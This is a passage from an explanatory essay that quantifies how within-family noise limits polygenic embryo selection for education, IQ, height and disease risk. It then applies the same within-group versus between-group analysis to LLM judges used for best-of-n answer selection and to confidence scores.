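Tan and colleagues think stratification is probably the main source of the noise. When they repeated the comparison with a method that removes part of the stratification from the estimates, most of the correlations rose to nearly 1. The correlation for education stayed clearly below 1, so the stratification this method can remove doesn't fully explain the result for education. That correlation also averaged only 0.547 in individual cohorts, compared with 0.689 in the pooled data, apparently because the bias at each variant differs between cohorts and partly cancels out when they are combined. Stratification would be expected to vary in this way, since the historical accidents that make a variant common in a rich area differ between countries. There is less reason to expect the effects of parents' genes to vary so much.

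Other researchers give parents a larger role. In *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, Mostafavi and Harpak estimated the weights of variants associated with each of 20 traits twice, once from siblings and once from unrelated people, with about the same precision. They used both sets of weights to predict the traits of other unrelated people. The two sets did equally well for BMI, but the sibling weights did clearly worse for schooling, household income and height. Mostafavi and Harpak think it likely that indirect effects explain at least part of the gap for schooling, and suggest that assortative mating may contribute to the gap for height. Their experiment can't rule out stratification, which would also help the weights from unrelated people predict outcomes among other unrelated people from the same country.

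The size of the parental share is disputed because the usual evidence for it, the association with untransmitted alleles, has the same weaknesses as a GWAS. Veller and Coop show mathematically that this association picks up the effects of both stratification and assortative mating. Kong's team adjusted for assortative mating and judged the bias to be small. Young (2023), in *Estimation of indirect genetic effects and heritability under assortative mating*, objects that the adjustment assumed a single generation of assortative mating and a perfect correlation between direct and parental effects, and that it included no measure of uncertainty. When Young allowed for many generations, he found that the usual estimates of genetic nurture were substantially biased and that no evidence of genetic nurture remained for height.

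Adopted children offer a check because they share a home but no recent ancestry with the parents who raise them. *Estimating effects of parents' cognitive and non-cognitive skills on offspring education* reports smaller parental effects from adoption data than from untransmitted alleles or sibling comparisons. The difference could come from stratification, assortative mating or influences before birth, but the study could not separate their contributions. *Social Background Effects on Educational Outcomes* summarises a 2024 analysis by Nivard and colleagues that found a small and statistically non-significant influence of the parents' own genes. The advantage seemed to come from the wider family line, for example through status and resources handed down over generations.

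The newest large study, *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026), does find indirect effects on school results. It used a Norwegian cohort with DNA from tens of thousands of complete trios. Children's direct effects explained 17% of the variance in national test results at age 10, and the model fitted best when it also included effects of the parents' genes, which were positively correlated with the direct effects. Corfield and colleagues caution, however, that neither of their methods for estimating indirect effects proves why parents' genotypes predict children's outcomes. The 30% from Iceland is therefore best read as a probable upper limit on the effect of the home in those data. Kelly and colleagues also say that the relative importance of the causes is unsettled for education.

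The answer matters most to anyone who wants to build a better score, because rescaling can correct inflation but not noise.

### Why education loses most and BMI least

All the causes are strong for education. Parents' schooling affects the home environment, average schooling differs between regions and classes, and partners tend to have similar schooling (a correlation of 0.43 in the couples Okbay and colleagues studied). The direct effects of common variants are also weak. Tan and colleagues estimate that they explain about 7% of the variance in education, half of what ordinary GWAS slopes suggest, so a given amount of bias distorts the score more than it would for height.

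The education score also picks up other characteristics of well-educated families. In ordinary GWAS results, variants that predict more schooling tend to predict a lower BMI, with a genetic correlation of −0.29. The correlation between the direct effects on the two traits is only −0.07. Most of the overlap seems to come from the social circumstances and partner choices of families with both more schooling and lower weight, rather than from genes that affect both traits in the same person.

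For BMI, the causes are weak. The correlation between partners' BMI scores was indistinguishable from zero in the British couples and at most 0.06 in Norway, compared with 0.14 for education. The δ/β of 0.96 also suggests that parents' BMI variants have little effect through the home, unless another bias cancels it. Height is an intermediate case. Partners match on height, which inflates the slopes, but the inflation is similar for all variants, so it has little effect on how well the score ranks siblings.

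Bias between families can also make a direct effect look smaller. In the Norwegian data, children with higher polygenic scores for education had slightly fewer depressive symptoms, with a slope of −0.03. When Corfield and colleagues held the parents' scores fixed, the slope doubled to −0.06. Here α had the opposite sign to δ, and the score predicted better within families than across them.

### Families that compensate for differences

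Besides the causes above, which change the population slope or the weights, parents may reduce the difference in outcome between their children by giving more help to the one who struggles at school. *The production of within-family inequality* (2023) looked for signs of this in more than 16,000 sibling pairs from UK Biobank. The association between education score and actual schooling was over 20% weaker for the siblings with the higher score in their pair than for those with the lower score.

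The pattern was strongest in well-off areas, where parents can presumably afford more help. It did not appear for height, which parents can hardly equalise, or among cousins, who usually grow up in different homes. The result for cousins also counts against the explanation that schooling has an upper limit, since a limit would affect them too. Still, the researchers did not observe what parents did, and they call for replication in other data.

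If families do compensate, the slope between siblings will understate the effect of a difference in score for an only child. A couple who choose one embryo and have only one child may then get a somewhat larger effect than the slope suggests. In a family with several children, compensation would even out some of the difference.

### Fitting a proxy to pooled data

Apart from compensation, all of these losses arise from how researchers fit the score. A GWAS fits each slope to predict the trait as well as possible across everyone in the sample. The fitting doesn't distinguish a variant that marks a prosperous region from one that affects learning, because both reduce the prediction error. Any proxy fitted to pooled data from many groups will likewise give weight to whatever marks the good groups, including advantages that every candidate in a group shares. More data of the same kind makes the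 estimate of β more precise but doesn't bring it closer to δ.

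## The expected gain from picking the best of n embryos

The gain from embryo selection is the expected difference in the grown child's trait between the embryo with the highest score and one picked at random from the same batch. It is the product of three numbers:

gain = i_n × σ × δ

Here δ is the direct effect of the score and σ is the standard deviation of the score among one couple's embryos. The selection intensity, i_n, is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the score and the trait are both measured in population standard deviations, the gain is in population standard deviations of the trait.

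The formula follows from the earlier split of each embryo's score into the parents' average, c, and a random deviation, xᵢ. The trait of the child it would become is

yᵢ = a + δxᵢ + eᵢ

The constant a covers everything the couple's children would share, and eᵢ covers all other differences between them. A random embryo has an expected deviation of zero, so its expected trait is a. Because the deviations are sums of many small effects, they are close to normally distributed, and the largest of n deviations averages i_n × σ. If eᵢ averages zero at every score, the expected trait of the top-scoring embryo is a + δ × i_n × σ, so the expected gain over a random embryo is δ × i_n × σ. The formula can be inaccurate at extreme scores if the errors are far from normal.

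### How widely one couple's embryos vary

The value of σ follows from the variance of the parents' average. Let the score have a variance of 1 in the population, and let the two parents' scores correlate at ρ. Then

variance of c = ¼(1 + 1 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ)/2

If the variance stays the same from one generation to the next, the children's total variance is also 1. The random deviations must supply whatever the parents' average does not:

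σ² = 1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2

When partners pair at random, ρ is 0 and σ is √½, or 0.71. For the education score, ρ was 0.175 in the British couples mentioned earlier, which gives a σ of 0.64 and lowers the gain by 9%. In the standard model of many small effects, the gain falls mainly because assortative mating widens the spread of scores in the whole population. One couple's embryos vary about as much as before in absolute terms, but less relative to the population.

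These are averages over couples. A parent with two identical copies of a variant always passes on the same version, so couples who carry two different copies at many positions have more varied embryos. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) show in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* that a couple with high scores can expect the same gain as a couple with low scores if their embryos vary equally.

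### How slowly the gain grows with n

For two embryos, the selection intensity has a simple exact value. The difference between two standard normal draws has an average size of 2/√π, and the larger draw lies half that distance above their mean, so i₂ = 1/√π = 0.56. Larger batches require numerical integration:

| Embryos (n) | i_n | Top score above the family average, in population SDs (ρ = 0) | Gain compared with n = 10 |
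|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 37% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 76% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 100% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 163% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 211% |

For large n, the intensity grows roughly as √(2 ln n). The chance that a normal draw exceeds a high value z falls roughly as e^(−z²/2). The maximum of n draws tends to lie near the value that each draw has a 1/n chance of exceeding, and setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n). This formula overestimates the intensity at realistic batch sizes (2.15 instead of 1.54 for n = 10), but it explains why each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

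Karavani and colleagues use a similar approximation, in which the gain is proportional to √(ln n), and conclude that 1,000 embryos would yield only about 1.7 times the gain from ten. The exact intensities give a ratio of 2.1, so the additional 990 embryos add only slightly more than the first ten did.

A better score helps more than more embryos, because the gain is proportional to δ. Raising δ by half raises the gain by half, whereas a couple with ten embryos would need almost 60 to get the same increase. The education score's δ is 0.556 times its population effect. Multiplying the selection intensity for ten embryos, 1.54, by 0.556 gives 0.86, which is almost exactly the selection intensity for three. The smaller slope between siblings therefore reduces the expected gain for a couple with ten embryos by about as much as losing seven of them would.

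### From 1.36 years of schooling to half a year

In 2021, researchers calculated how much embryo selection could increase years of schooling. They first considered choosing the person with the highest score among ten unrelated people. That person would have 1.55 more years of schooling on average than a random member of the group. The children of IVF patients will grow up in different circumstances from the people in the GWAS, and variants may have slightly different effects there. Assuming a genetic correlation of 0.87 between the two environments reduced the gain to 1.36 years. For ten embryos from one couple, the gain was 0.53 years, which is 39% of 1.36.

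The formula gives almost the same ratio. The selection intensity is the same for ten people and ten embryos, so it cancels, leaving σ × δ/β. With random mating, σ is 0.707, and Okbay and colleagues measured the ratio of direct to population effects, δ/β, at 0.556. The product is 0.39. The smaller spread alone would reduce 1.36 years to 0.96, and the lower slope reduces that to 0.53. The 2021 team reached its figure another way, so this calculation only checks that the two results are consistent. Lowering σ to 0.64 to allow for the similarity of partners would make the gain 0.49 years. The team described its numbers as a best case.

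For other traits, embryos retain more of the gain. The same calculation gives 58% for cognitive performance, 64% for height and 68% for BMI. The halved variance would limit all of them to 71% even with no loss of slope.

The outcome for any one child is very uncertain. For couples of European ancestry, the 95% prediction interval runs from 3.2 years less schooling than the random pick to 4.2 years more. If the differences are normally distributed, about four in ten selected children would get less schooling than the random pick. The expected gain is smaller for other ancestries because most GWAS participants have been of European descent. The team estimated gains of 0.40 years for embryos of admixed American ancestry, 0.35 for East Asian ancestry and 0.23 for African ancestry. It still noted that gains of this size would exceed the effects of many educational and other environmental programmes.

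Advocates had presented the benefit more favourably by imagining a couple with two embryos, one in the bottom fifth of education scores and one in the top fifth. Among adults, about 10% of the bottom fifth complete college, compared with 45% to 60% of the top fifth. But those adults come from different families, and a couple with two embryos has less than a 3% chance of getting one in each of these fifths. Comparing the best embryo with the worst is also misleading, because without scores the couple would have picked at random.

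### A test on real families

Karavani and colleagues simulated embryos by combining the DNA of real adults. For height, they used 102 Ashkenazi Jewish couples and a score that explained 24.3% of the variance. For IQ, they used 919 young Greek men, whose genomes they paired at random, and a score that explained 4.3%. Picking the top-scoring embryo of ten gained about 3 centimetres or 3 IQ points, and picking from five gained about 2.5 centimetres or 2.5 points. These figures are based on each score's accuracy among unrelated people. Using accuracy within families would make little difference for height, but a δ/β of 0.824 would lower the IQ gains by almost a fifth.

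The team then treated the adult children of 28 large families, which had almost ten children on average, as if each family's children had been embryos in one batch. On average, the child with the highest height score was taller than the family's mean by about as much as the model predicted. In some families that child was as much as 10 centimetres taller than the mean, but in five families the top-scoring child was shorter than the mean.

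The top-scoring child was the tallest in only seven of the 28 families. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven children from each family, the top-scoring child was the tallest 31.5% of the time, close to the 33.4% expected from theory and about twice the 14% expected from a random pick. On average across all families, the tallest child was about 3 centimetres taller than the top-scoring one. Selecting by score also gained about 3 centimetres, roughly half the gain from a perfect choice.

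That fraction is the recovery, and under the normal model it has a simple form. A perfect chooser gains i_n times the standard deviation of the trait itself among siblings. Dividing the two gains cancels i_n:

recovery = δσ / (standard deviation of the trait among siblings)

Recovery is the gain from selecting on the polygenic score as a fraction of the gain from selecting with perfect prediction. It equals the correlation between siblings' differences in score and their differences in the trait, so the correlations that Lello and colleagues measured imply recoveries of about 55% for height and 9% for education. Having more embryos raises both gains in the same proportion, which leaves the recovery unchanged.

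Even a much better score would leave wide uncertainty about a child's IQ. Karavani and colleagues considered a hypothetical polygenic score for IQ that explains 15% of the variance and, together with the parents' IQs, captures everything heritable about the trait. For parents of average IQ choosing among ten embryos, the child's expected IQ would be about 106, with a 95% interval from 88 to 125. The child would have about a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average.

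### Why the selection rule matters for disease

Researchers usually relate a continuous polygenic score to a yes-or-no disease outcome with the liability threshold model. In this model, everyone has an unobserved liability, the normally distributed sum of genetic and other risk factors, and people whose liability exceeds a threshold become ill. Choosing the lowest-scoring of n embryos lowers the child's expected liability by i_n × σ × δ, the same formula used for the change in height.

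*Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) compares two rules for using a risk score. The clinic can exclude embryos with very high scores and pick at random from the rest, or it can transfer the embryo with the lowest score. The paper measures the benefit as a relative reduction in risk, so a fall from 5% to 3% counts as 40%.

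Excluding only embryos in the top 2% of scores reduced risk by less than 10% for any score that explained up to 10% of the variance in liability, about the most that available scores explain for most common diseases. At most one in ten batches of five embryos contains an embryo with such a high score, so the rule usually changes nothing. Most people who develop a disease also don't have extreme scores. The risk reduction is largest when the clinic excludes embryos in roughly the top quarter to half of scores.

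Choosing the lowest score among five embryos reduced risk much further, by about half for diseases that affect up to 5% of people, again with a score that explains 10% of the variance. With δ = √0.10 = 0.32, the formula gives a shift in liability of only 1.16 × 0.71 × 0.32 = 0.26 standard deviations. But many of the people beyond the disease threshold are only just beyond it, because the normal distribution falls steeply in its tail. This shift, together with the slightly smaller variance among selected embryos, therefore lowers a 5% risk to about 2.7%.

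Lencz and colleagues illustrate the effect with their earlier estimate of a 2.5-point gain in IQ. If an IQ below 70 counted as a disorder, a third of those affected would have an IQ between 67.5 and 70. Raising everyone by 2.5 points would cut the number of cases by a third, although no individual would have changed much.

The value of such a reduction depends on the disease. In The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev simulates choosing among ten embryos to avoid severe obesity, defined as a BMI above 40. The risk falls by almost 45%, but average BMI falls by only one or two points. A person whose BMI drops from 41 to 40 no longer counts as severely obese but has nearly all the same health problems. Cancer is different because a person either has a malignant tumour or doesn't, and a slightly lower liability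 can prevent one.

Gusev thinks the obesity example is often the better guide to psychiatric disorders. He simulated replacing a child who would have had a severe form of schizophrenia, which occurs in the top 1% of liability, with the best of 10 to 20 embryos. The replacement had only 30% to 40% of the risk of the severe form, but most replacements who avoided it were still in the top 5% of liability. If symptoms become gradually milder as liability falls, selection makes the illness somewhat milder rather than preventing it.

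The 2021 paper found the same pattern for unusually short stature. Selection reduced the risk from 2.3% to about 0.5% but added only 2.5 centimetres to expected height.

A large relative reduction in risk can also be a small absolute one when a disease is rare. The team estimated that selection would reduce the risk of type 1 diabetes by 35% for couples of European ancestry. The lifetime risk in the United States is 0.34%, so the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, or about one case avoided for every 800 selected children. For type 2 diabetes, the relative reduction was 16%, but the lifetime risk is 35.3%, so the absolute reduction was 5.5 points.

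Family history can make selection more worthwhile. For a disease that affects 5% of people, Lencz and colleagues calculate that a child with one affected parent has a 10% risk. Choosing the embryo with the lowest score out of five would reduce that risk to 5.8%, close to the general population's.

### Competing estimates for IQ

Gusev first estimates the largest IQ gain possible with a score built from common variants. In the sibling study by Howe and colleagues, these variants explain 14% of the variance in cognitive ability within families. A perfect common-variant score would therefore have a slope of √0.14, or 0.37, and picking the best of ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points. With the score available when he wrote, which explained 4.9%, the gain would be about 3.5 points. For education, common variants explain only 4% of the variance, and he puts the maximum gain at about ten months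 of schooling.

*Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an older cost-benefit analysis, put the upper limit on the gain from picking the best of ten embryos at 9 points. It assumed that common variants explain at least 33% of the variance in intelligence scores, an estimate based on unrelated people. Replacing 33% with the 14% found within families reduces the limit to 6 points.

The 2026 cognitive score already described comes close to Gusev's ceiling. With random mating and a standard deviation of 15 IQ points, the formula gives the following gains:

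| Basis of the estimate | δ | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier score (4.9% of variance) | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Gusev's within-family ceiling (14%) | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| 2026 score, test as taken | 0.355 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 2026 score, corrected for unreliability | 0.456 | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The corrected gain of 7.4 points doesn't necessarily conflict with Gusev's ceiling of 6, because the ceiling applies to test scores and the corrected gain to the ability behind them. If the tests behind the 14% were as unreliable as the short one in UK Biobank, the same correction would raise the ceiling to 7.8 points.

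A larger uncertainty is how much the new score's slope shrinks within families. If δ/β were about one half, as in the British twins, the corrected gain would fall to 3.2 points for five embryos and 4.3 for ten. The sibling test of the new score points to the earlier, higher figures, but the doubts already described about that research still apply.

Gusev also argues that even 6 points is a small gain, because one person's scores on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. This variation helps explain why parents could never see the benefit in their own child's test results. It is a weaker argument that the gain is small, because a real difference in ability remains when testing errors average out over repeated tests.

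Companies' claims are similar to the corrected estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, whose author declares a conflict of interest, reports that the company Herasight promises about 6 points from five embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* describes a model that Nucleus presented in September 2026, with a predicted gap of 14.3 points between the best and worst of ten embryos. Nucleus puts the gain over an average embryo at 7.2 points, which is half that gap, as expected by symmetry. The company also says its model explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability within families. This is consistent with its other figures, since a slope of √0.19 gives a gain of 7.1 points.

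That 19% is above Gusev's ceiling of 14%. The company may have corrected for unreliable tests, the ceiling may be too low, or the model may perform less well than claimed. In the same month, the National Advertising Division, which oversees advertising standards for American industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the evidence did not show the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. Both sides' figures could be right, because a score can raise the average outcome by several points and still usually miss the best embryo, as the height score did in most of the 28 families.

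### Losses between embryo and birth

The formula counts only embryos that could become a child. Lencz and colleagues assume that every embryo would lead to a live birth if transferred, which is rarely true. A typical treatment cycle produces three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five. Many embryos also have the wrong number of chromosomes (aneuploidy), which usually prevents a healthy birth. Karavani and colleagues cite aneuploidy rates of 35% for women aged 35 and 60% for women aged 40.

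Suppose a 40-year-old woman has ten embryos and uses the corrected 2026 score for IQ. If all ten were usable, the expected gain would be 7.4 points. If six are aneuploid, four remain, so i₄ is 1.03, which lowers the expected gain to 5.0 points.

Some transfers will also fail. Suppose each of the four embryos has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, regardless of its score, and the couple transfer them one at a time, from the highest score down, until one succeeds. The child then comes from the highest-scoring embryo among those that would have succeeded, and there may be only one or two of those. Averaging over how many would have succeeded, and leaving out the one case in 16 in which all four fail, gives an effective selection intensity of 0.52. The expected gain is then 2.5 points, a third of the original figure.

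Further treatment cycles can add embryos, but each involves hormone injections, a minor operation and considerable expense, and the mother is older each time. Researchers may eventually be able to make eggs from stem cells and produce hundreds of embryos. According to the table of selection intensities, the expected gain would be 63% larger with a hundred usable embryos than with ten.

Clinics already choose embryos by a quality grade based on their appearance under the microscope, which helps predict whether a transfer will succeed. In a simulation with a breast cancer score, Wang and colleagues found that the embryo with the best score and the embryo with the best quality grade typically differed by 10 to 12 points in score ranking. A couple who put the chance of a birth first and chose the embryo with the best grade would give up that difference.

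Selecting for several traits at once further reduces the gain in each. If a couple add up T unrelated scores with equal weight, the standard deviation of the sum is √T times that of a single score. The top embryo's advantage in the sum is therefore √T times as large, but it is spread over T traits, so each trait gains only 1/√T of what it would have gained alone. With four unrelated traits, the gain in each is halved. The reduction is smaller when the scores are positively correlated and larger when they are negatively correlated.

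## The same loss in judges and confidence scores for language models

Landesberg tested best-of-n selection on 5,000 prompts that people had sent to Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. Each prompt came with four answers from Llama models of two sizes. Every answer had a stored reference label between 0 and 1, which served as the target. The judge, GPT-5, scored the quality of each answer separately, using a whole number from 0 to 100.

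The judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 across all answers, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the top-scoring answer recovered 21% of the possible gain (95% confidence interval 19% to 23%). The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

### How little of the correlation comes from within prompts

Some prompts get good answers from every model, and the judge and the labels agree fairly well about which prompts these are. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. With these shares, the identity that splits a correlation into two parts gives

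0.47 = 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27

Landesberg reports the shares and the two correlations but not this sum. The correlation between prompt averages, 0.53, follows from the other numbers. The second product is 0.06, so only about 13% of the overall correlation comes from within prompts. If the judge kept its prompt averages but scored the answers to each prompt at random, its overall correlation would still be 0.41. If its scores correlated perfectly with the labels within every prompt, the overall correlation would rise only to 0.63.

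About 28% of the education score's correlation with schooling comes from within families, where half of the score's variance lies and the slope is 0.556 times the population slope (0.5 × 0.556 ≈ 0.28). The share is 21% for a family of four siblings measured from their own average, which is a fairer comparison with four answers.

The judge's slope falls about as much as the education score's. Converting its correlations to slopes, again from Landesberg's figures, gives

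δ/β = (0.267 / 0.471) × √(0.19 / 0.26) = 0.48

A ten-point score gap between two answers to the same prompt therefore predicts a label gap about half as large as a ten-point gap does across all answers. The within-group share is smaller for the judge mainly because only 26% of its score variance lies within prompts.

### Whether the within-prompt correlation predicts recovery

Landesberg derives the same rule for answers that holds for embryos. If scores and qualities follow a joint normal distribution within each prompt, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. The main judge's recovery was 21%, somewhat below the 27% expected under this rule.

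Landesberg also ran five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts. The table compares each judge's results with the rule individually, which Landesberg did not do.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery predicted by the rule | Observed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 70% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 47% | 44% |
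| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 23% | 19% |

The rule's predictions are off by about 3.5 percentage points on average and by 6 at most. Using the overall correlation to predict recovery would overestimate it for every judge, by 11 to 23 points. But the rule is still too rough to rank judges of similar quality. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower within-prompt correlation than GPT-4.1-mini but a higher recovery.

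It also fails badly in some of Landesberg's smaller tests. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the within-prompt correlation was 0.63 but recovery was 87%. With GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5.2 supplying the reference labels, the correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2%. Correlation depends on the scores of all the answers, whereas recovery depends only on which answer scores highest. A judge that identifies one outstanding answer but misranks the rest will therefore recover more than its correlation suggests, while one that identifies only the worst answers will recover less.

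Rescaling the scores can raise the overall correlation without improving any choice. Landesberg fitted a rising curve to convert each judge's scores into expected labels. Across the five judges, this raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average and lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. A rising curve keeps the answers in the same order, so it can affect the pick only by creating or breaking ties.

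### Tied scores

A polygenic score adds up many small weights, so two embryos practically never get exactly the same score, but a judge that has to reply with a whole number often gives two answers the same score. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to one prompt tied 66.5% of the time, while the labels tied on only 16% of pairs. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers shared the top score 99% of the time, so nearly every pick was a random choice among tied answers.

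The small number of levels cannot explain this on its own. If a judge used 20 levels equally often and without regard to the prompt, only 5% of pairs would tie. In Landesberg's simulation, reducing a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. More likely, the judge uses most of its scale to distinguish between prompts, so answers to the same prompt get the same score or neighbouring ones.

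Landesberg obtained some of the missing information by showing GPT-5 both answers at once for 7,000 pairs and asking which was better. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The separate scores had tied on 3,662 pairs whose labels differed. GPT-5 now named a winner in almost all of these and was right 78.5% of the time. About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both recovery figures.

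With four answers per prompt, the results conflict. In one analysis, Landesberg ranked the answers by the comparisons they had won, and recovery rose from 21% to 51%. But hardly any prompts had all six possible comparisons. In a stricter test with all six, comparing pairs did worse than scoring answers separately. Recovery fell from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts, and the comparisons used more than twice as much text. Both samples are small. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was also far higher here than in the main benchmark (80% versus 21%), so recovery evidently depends heavily on the test.

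Forcing a judge to choose between two answers it scores almost equally can also produce a noisy result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined two small OpenAI models whose average scores for two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The models still named winners when they compared the answers directly, but for many questions with almost equal scores, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. Landesberg's judge was also less accurate on close pairs, with an accuracy of 66% when the gap between their labels was small and 94% when it was large.

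Another remedy keeps the separate scores but calculates each one as a probability-weighted average. Before replying, a judge computes a probability for each possible score, and the usual practice is to take the most likely one. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another answer a 90% chance of an 8 and a 10% chance of a 9. Both would score 8, but their averages are 8.4 and 8.1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the average more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. The advantage shrinks if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because it then tends to put nearly all the probability on one score.

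Landesberg tried something similar, averaging five scores from the judge for each answer. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but the share of correct picks rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking ties helps only to the extent that the judge's scores reflect which of the tied answers is correct.

### How candidates and labels affect the result

The main analysis left out a fifth, deliberately bad answer to each prompt in the main benchmark. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the four ordinary answers. When an ordinary answer was compared with a bad one, the judge scored the ordinary answer higher in 98% of the comparisons that did not tie. Recovery rose because both gains are measured against a random pick, which now landed on the bad answer one time in five. Advocates of embryo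 selection made their scores look better in a similar way when they compared an embryo from the top fifth with one from the bottom fifth. Within-prompt figures are therefore only informative if the candidates resemble those the judge will be used to score.

The four ordinary answers did not come from a single policy either. Two came from the smaller Llama model under the same instructions, one from that model under different instructions, and one from the larger model. In ordinary best-of-n selection, one policy writes all the candidates, which probably makes them more alike. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much. Nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. Differences between prompts accounted for 44% of the variance in the answers' judged utility, models' general advantages for 7%, their advantages on particular prompts for 24%,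 and differences between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt for 25%. Only the last 25% remains when one model writes all the candidates, which is less than half of the variance that a chooser with access to all nine models could use.

Landesberg's only test with a single policy had 24 prompts. Llama-3.3-70B wrote four answers to each, GPT-4.1-mini judged them and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2%. The 2% is very uncertain with so few prompts, but the test suggests that the loss also occurs when all the candidates come from the same model.

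The reference labels are another weakness, because Landesberg took them from an earlier data release and does not say who or what produced them. If a model similar to GPT-5.2 produced them, GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.87 as a judge would partly reflect the similarity between the two models. Faulty labels can also reverse a comparison. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) found this in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, where human labels overturned a ranking based on exact matches with listed answers.

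Random errors in the labels would also make the loss look larger than it is. If they made up 10% of the labels' total variance, they would account for more than half of the 19% that lies within prompts. Correcting for them would raise the overall correlation only from 0.47 to 0.50, but the within-prompt correlation would rise from 0.27 to 0.39. An unreliable cognitive test lowers the correlation of differences between siblings in the same way. The slope ratio of 0.48 would not change, because random errors in an outcome do not bias a slope.

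### Confidence in answers to the same question

Language models can also score their own answers by estimating how likely each one is to be correct. Developers use these confidence scores to choose among several answers to a question. They usually check whether the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without helping to choose between answers to the same question. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it gives every answer to an easy question 95% confidence and every answer to a hard one 5%, it is perfectly calibrated. But all the answers to each question have the same confidence, so the scores are useless for choosing between them.

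Taubenfeld and colleagues measure how well confidence scores separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question. They pair each correct answer with each incorrect answer to that question and count how often the correct one has the higher confidence, which they call within-question discrimination. They tested four kinds of confidence score on nine open models and four sets of reasoning problems, sampling 30 answers per question. The scores served as weights in a vote among the answers. The last column of the table shows how many fewer answers the weighted vote needed than an unweighted one to reach the same accuracy.

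| Confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability the model gives to "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful. It had only two possible values, the fewest of the four, so many answers to a question must have tied. But the second-best calibrated score was the most useful, so better calibration did not consistently mean less usefulness. Within-question discrimination ranked all four scores in order of usefulness, which is encouraging but not strong evidence with so few scores. The 46% saving also shows that a weak signal can be worth having, because a vote combines the signal from many answers instead of relying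 on the single most confident one.

For scores that predict right or wrong, researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits it in the same way as a correlation:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC

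Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question, and it is usually tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated five reasoning models' probabilities were on the most likely next words as the models solved mathematical and scientific problems. This certainty score ranked 80.1% of pairs from different questions correctly, but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. Across all pairs the figure was 79.9%, because 99% of them came from different questions. Even a perfect ranking within questions would have raised it only to about 80.3%.

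If researchers collect only one answer per question, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC doesn't measure how well a score can be used to choose among answers to the same question. A GWAS of unrelated people likewise includes only one person from each family, so it makes no comparisons within families.

Bulut shows how misleading a pooled score can be. Earlier work had reported that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could predict from the first four tokens of an attempt (words or parts of words) whether it would succeed. Bulut rebuilt this probe for a small reasoning model and obtained a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within problems, the same probe scored 0.496, no better than chance. This within-problem result comes from only 22 problems, but they had 256 attempts each and accounted for 94% of the failures in the data. On 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor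 that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same problem reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873.

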